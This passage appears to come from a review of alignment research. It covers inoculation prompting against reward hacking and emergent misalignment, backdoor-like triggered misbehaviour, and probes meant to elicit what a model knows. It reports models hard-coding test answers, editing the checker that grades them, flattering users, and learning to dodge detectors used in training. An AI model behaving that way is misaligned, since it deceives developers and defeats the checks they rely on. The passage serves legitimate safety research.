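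In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding its answer. They added a request to the training prompts for code that worked on that test and failed on other inputs. When prompted without the request after training, the model wrote more correct programs and cheated less than a model trained on the same data with ordinary prompts. With two of the four requests they tried, it also wrote more correct programs than it had before training, even though every training example was a cheat. Wichers and colleagues think the model still learned useful skills from the examples, such as correct syntax.

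The wording of the request greatly affects the result. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence starting with "Respond". Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the requests that produce the most bad behaviour before training. In four of their five tests, the amount of bad behaviour a request produced before training correlated with its later success, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, this method could not guide the choice because none of the requests made the untrained model cheat.

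Those experiments used fixed examples, while RLHF rewards answers that the model produces itself. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports an encouraging result from reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles, where a model could cheat by changing the program that checked its answer. Two Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time when given the extra instruction used in training, but hardly at all without it.

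Inoculation may also limit emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave much more widely. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) finds that models that learned to cheat under an inoculation prompt scored about the same on misalignment tests as models that never learned to cheat. In the same study, training a model on documents that presented such cheating as compatible with good behaviour didn't provide the same protection, even though the model came to express this belief, including under hostile questioning.

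However, prompts can still bring out the bad behaviour. A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models trained on insecure code with a prompt that called the model malicious and evil. These models behaved well by default, but the prompts "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code" each brought back some of the wider misbehaviour.

In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found the same weakness with three sets of training data. Harmless prompts could trigger misbehaviour if they had a similar form to the inoculation prompt, even when they meant the opposite. The problem shrank but didn't disappear when the models trained on their own answers or when the examples included reasoning. This matters in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its production models.

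Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, tried to reduce these accidental triggers. They set aside 5% of the data, all examples without the bad behaviour, and paired these with varied ordinary prompts. They repeated these examples to make up a quarter of the training, and inoculated everything else. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, this reduced misbehaviour under unrelated prompts and preserved more of the wanted behaviour than standard inoculation. Their method still did better than standard inoculation on the same repeated examples, so the varied prompts explain part of the improvement.

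Letting bad examples into the small group considerably increased unwanted behaviour, while leaving good examples among the inoculated ones did little harm. A developer should therefore exclude anything doubtful from the small group. This is easy when the flaw is text in capital letters, as in one of the test cases, but much harder with accepted errors, because the evaluator has already passed them as clean. However, a developer who needs only 5% of the data can check that 5% far more thoroughly than the rest.

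Inoculation and evaluation-conditioned training both work without a detector for each mistake, but both require the developer to know what kind of mistake to expect. Inoculation tries to cut the link between flawed training examples and ordinary use, while evaluation-conditioned training keeps that link and tries to teach the model how its behaviour should change as evaluators improve. Evaluation-conditioned training could in principle extend to flaws nobody has named, but neither of its experiments tested this, and the researchers left a direct comparison with inoculation for later.

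Developers can also penalise a known kind of cheating when they can detect it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares penalties with inoculation in a coding task and in medical conversations where part of the reward was for flattery. The best methods performed about as well as training in which cheating was impossible, without a significant increase in cheating. The paper also warns about imperfect monitors, which would leave some cheating unpenalised.

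### Looking for what the model knows

The linear probes that Burns and colleagues trained suggest that a model may contain the right answer even if training has taught it to say something else. But those probes needed correct labels, which are missing for tasks that people can't judge.

Contrast-consistent search, a method from 2022, tries to do without labels. It takes a statement and pairs it with both possible answers, "true" and "false". A probe reads the model's activations for each version and gives the probability that the version is correct, *p*⁺ for "true" and *p*⁻ for "false". Training minimises

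$$\bigl(p^{+} - (1 - p^{-})\bigr)^2 + \min(p^{+}, p^{-})^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second term is zero when at least one probability is zero, which stops the probe from answering 50% to everything.

Other features besides truth have this pattern. For example, many people wrongly believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon with the naked eye. For that claim, a probe that tracks the truth gives *p*⁺ = 0 and *p*⁻ = 1, while a probe that tracks popular belief might give *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0. Both have a loss of zero, so training may find whichever feature is more prominent in the model's activations, which in a language model could well be popular belief.

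Correct labels on easy questions don't solve this by themselves, because the probe, like the SmartVault's reporter, could match them either by translating the information inside the model or by simulating what people would believe.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how easily features other than truth can throw off unsupervised elicitation methods. They gave a Llama model a correct and an incorrect solution to each mathematics problem, and added a character who agreed with one of them at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changes of tense usually by less than 2.

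Another test applied the methods to sorting political statements into true and false. Nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy, even though the prompt was about accuracy. Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs among the features that could displace truth in the same way, but didn't test that case directly.

Some methods skip the probe and ask the model to label a whole set of questions consistently. One has the model label some examples, puts those labels into the next prompt as if they were correct, and repeats this several times. A related method searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On small training sets, fine-tuning on the labels this second method finds has matched fine-tuning on correct labels. Like contrast-consistent search, these methods can select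 a set of popular misconceptions instead of the truth, because misconceptions can also be consistent and easy to predict.

Rare mistakes are another problem. Canavan and colleagues tested the methods on telling malicious computer commands from safe ones, using a score where 0.5 meant guessing and 1 meant a perfect ranking. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from those examples scored above 0.75. A probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers scored 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model, even though the tasks are very different, but only 0.67 on an 8-billion-parameter model. Combining easy labels with unsupervised methods, or averaging many probes, sometimes helped but wasn't reliable.

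A good test of any such method needs a model that can produce the right answer but gives a different one. Researchers can make one by training a model to answer wrongly in set contexts, for instance whenever a certain name appears in the prompt. Its answers in other contexts show which questions it can answer correctly, and researchers can check whether a probe still finds the correct answers when the model gives false ones. Mallen and colleagues built "quirky" language models for this purpose in 2024.

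Probes that work on models trained to switch into bad behaviour on cue may not work on models trained with RLHF, as Wen and colleagues found when they used a probe to look for faulty programs. The first kind of model probably has some internal sign of the switch, which a probe can learn to detect without learning anything about correctness. The model trained with RLHF may have had no internal representation that its programs were wrong, which would have left the probe nothing to detect. A closer test would use false answers that match what people commonly believe, so that a probe for truth and a probe for popular belief would give different results.

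Probes could also help during training by flagging answers that the model seems to know are false. But any detector used in training becomes part of the evaluator, and the model can learn to avoid what the detector catches. Developers can avoid this by using a probe only for testing, but they still have to find out whether it detects truth or belief. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures could go unnoticed, because people need these methods most where they have no correct answers to check them against. They recommend first trying new methods on data with known distractions, where researchers can at least see which methods fail.
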